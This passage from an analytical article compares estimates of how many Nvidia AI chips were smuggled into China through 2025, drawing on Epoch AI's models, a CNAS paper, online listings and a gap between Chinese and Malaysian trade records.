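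### Combining the two

Epoch AI averages a draw from each model in every run, giving more weight to diversion because its cases have specific quantities:

| Estimate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either of the others because a low draw from one model is usually combined with a higher draw from the other. It is about as wide as an average of two independent estimates would be. But the estimates aren't fully independent, since five of the cases appear in the evidence for both and much of the remaining evidence comes from the same newspapers.

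Averaging also assumes that the truth lies between the models. If one of them may simply be wrong, a better method is to pick one at random in each run. Picking each with equal probability would give a median near 620,000 and an interval of about 200,000 to 2 million. The central estimate hardly changes, but the published interval is probably too narrow.

Subtracting the chips held by the buyers Epoch AI tracks and the installed capacity of the neoclouds from Nvidia's total leaves about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for everyone else at the end of 2025, which is a rough upper limit. The median estimate of 660,000 is within that limit. The upper end of 1.6 million exceeds it, and would be possible only if some chips credited to known owners had gone to China.

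Epoch AI describes the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's computing power. That share also depends on how many Ascend chips Huawei made. If Huawei had made only 200,000 in 2025, China's legal and domestic supply would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents smaller, and the smuggled share would be about 45%.

### The earlier estimate for 2024

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

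Epoch AI's 660,000 is nearly five times as high, but most of the gap comes from definitions. The CNAS figure is in chips and covers one year, while Epoch AI's is in H100-equivalents and covers everything through 2025. Epoch AI published a comparison on matching terms, using a projection for 2025 by the newsletter ChinaTalk (90% intervals in brackets):

| | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
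| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The estimates for chips in 2024 differ by about a quarter. Adding 2025 multiplies Epoch AI's count by 2.8, and converting the combined count to H100-equivalents multiplies it by another 1.4. The conversion raises the total because Epoch AI believes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, citing press reports and the Supermicro indictment.

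The agreement among the chip estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and volumes largely from the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk's projection starts from the CNAS result.

Grunewald and Fist also found 57 online listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,000 GPUs, which they round to 100,000. They warn that some listings were probably fake and that larger deals wouldn't appear online. Stock on one date also differs from a year's sales, so they treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

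### Trade records that don't match

Customs data offer a check that doesn't depend on court cases or journalists. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because smugglers have less reason to hide a shipment from Chinese officials than from Malaysian ones, since selling the chips is legal in China.

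The same pattern can appear without smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to China, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Such sales could account for a large gap, and the servers might not contain accelerators.

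Goods that only pass through a country may not appear in its export statistics. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes servers seized in an airport free trade zone, with paperwork that called them computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) also describes servers declared as other goods. Wrong labels and honest differences in classification create a gap in the server category even when both countries record the shipment.

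Differences in how the two countries value and date shipments explain less of this gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these typically add only a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January affect the totals only at the start and end of the two-year period.

Trade records from only one side are even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was also building many data centres, so the rise doesn't show how much of the equipment was sent on to other countries.

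If the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggled servers, with the prices and chips alleged in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 100,000 GPUs, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, and if Chinese customs recorded those, the total would be 50,000 to 70,000 GPUs. Either result is compatible with Epoch AI's total, since Malaysia is only one route. But some of these servers may also appear in the indictments and press reports, so adding them to the diversion cases could count them twice.
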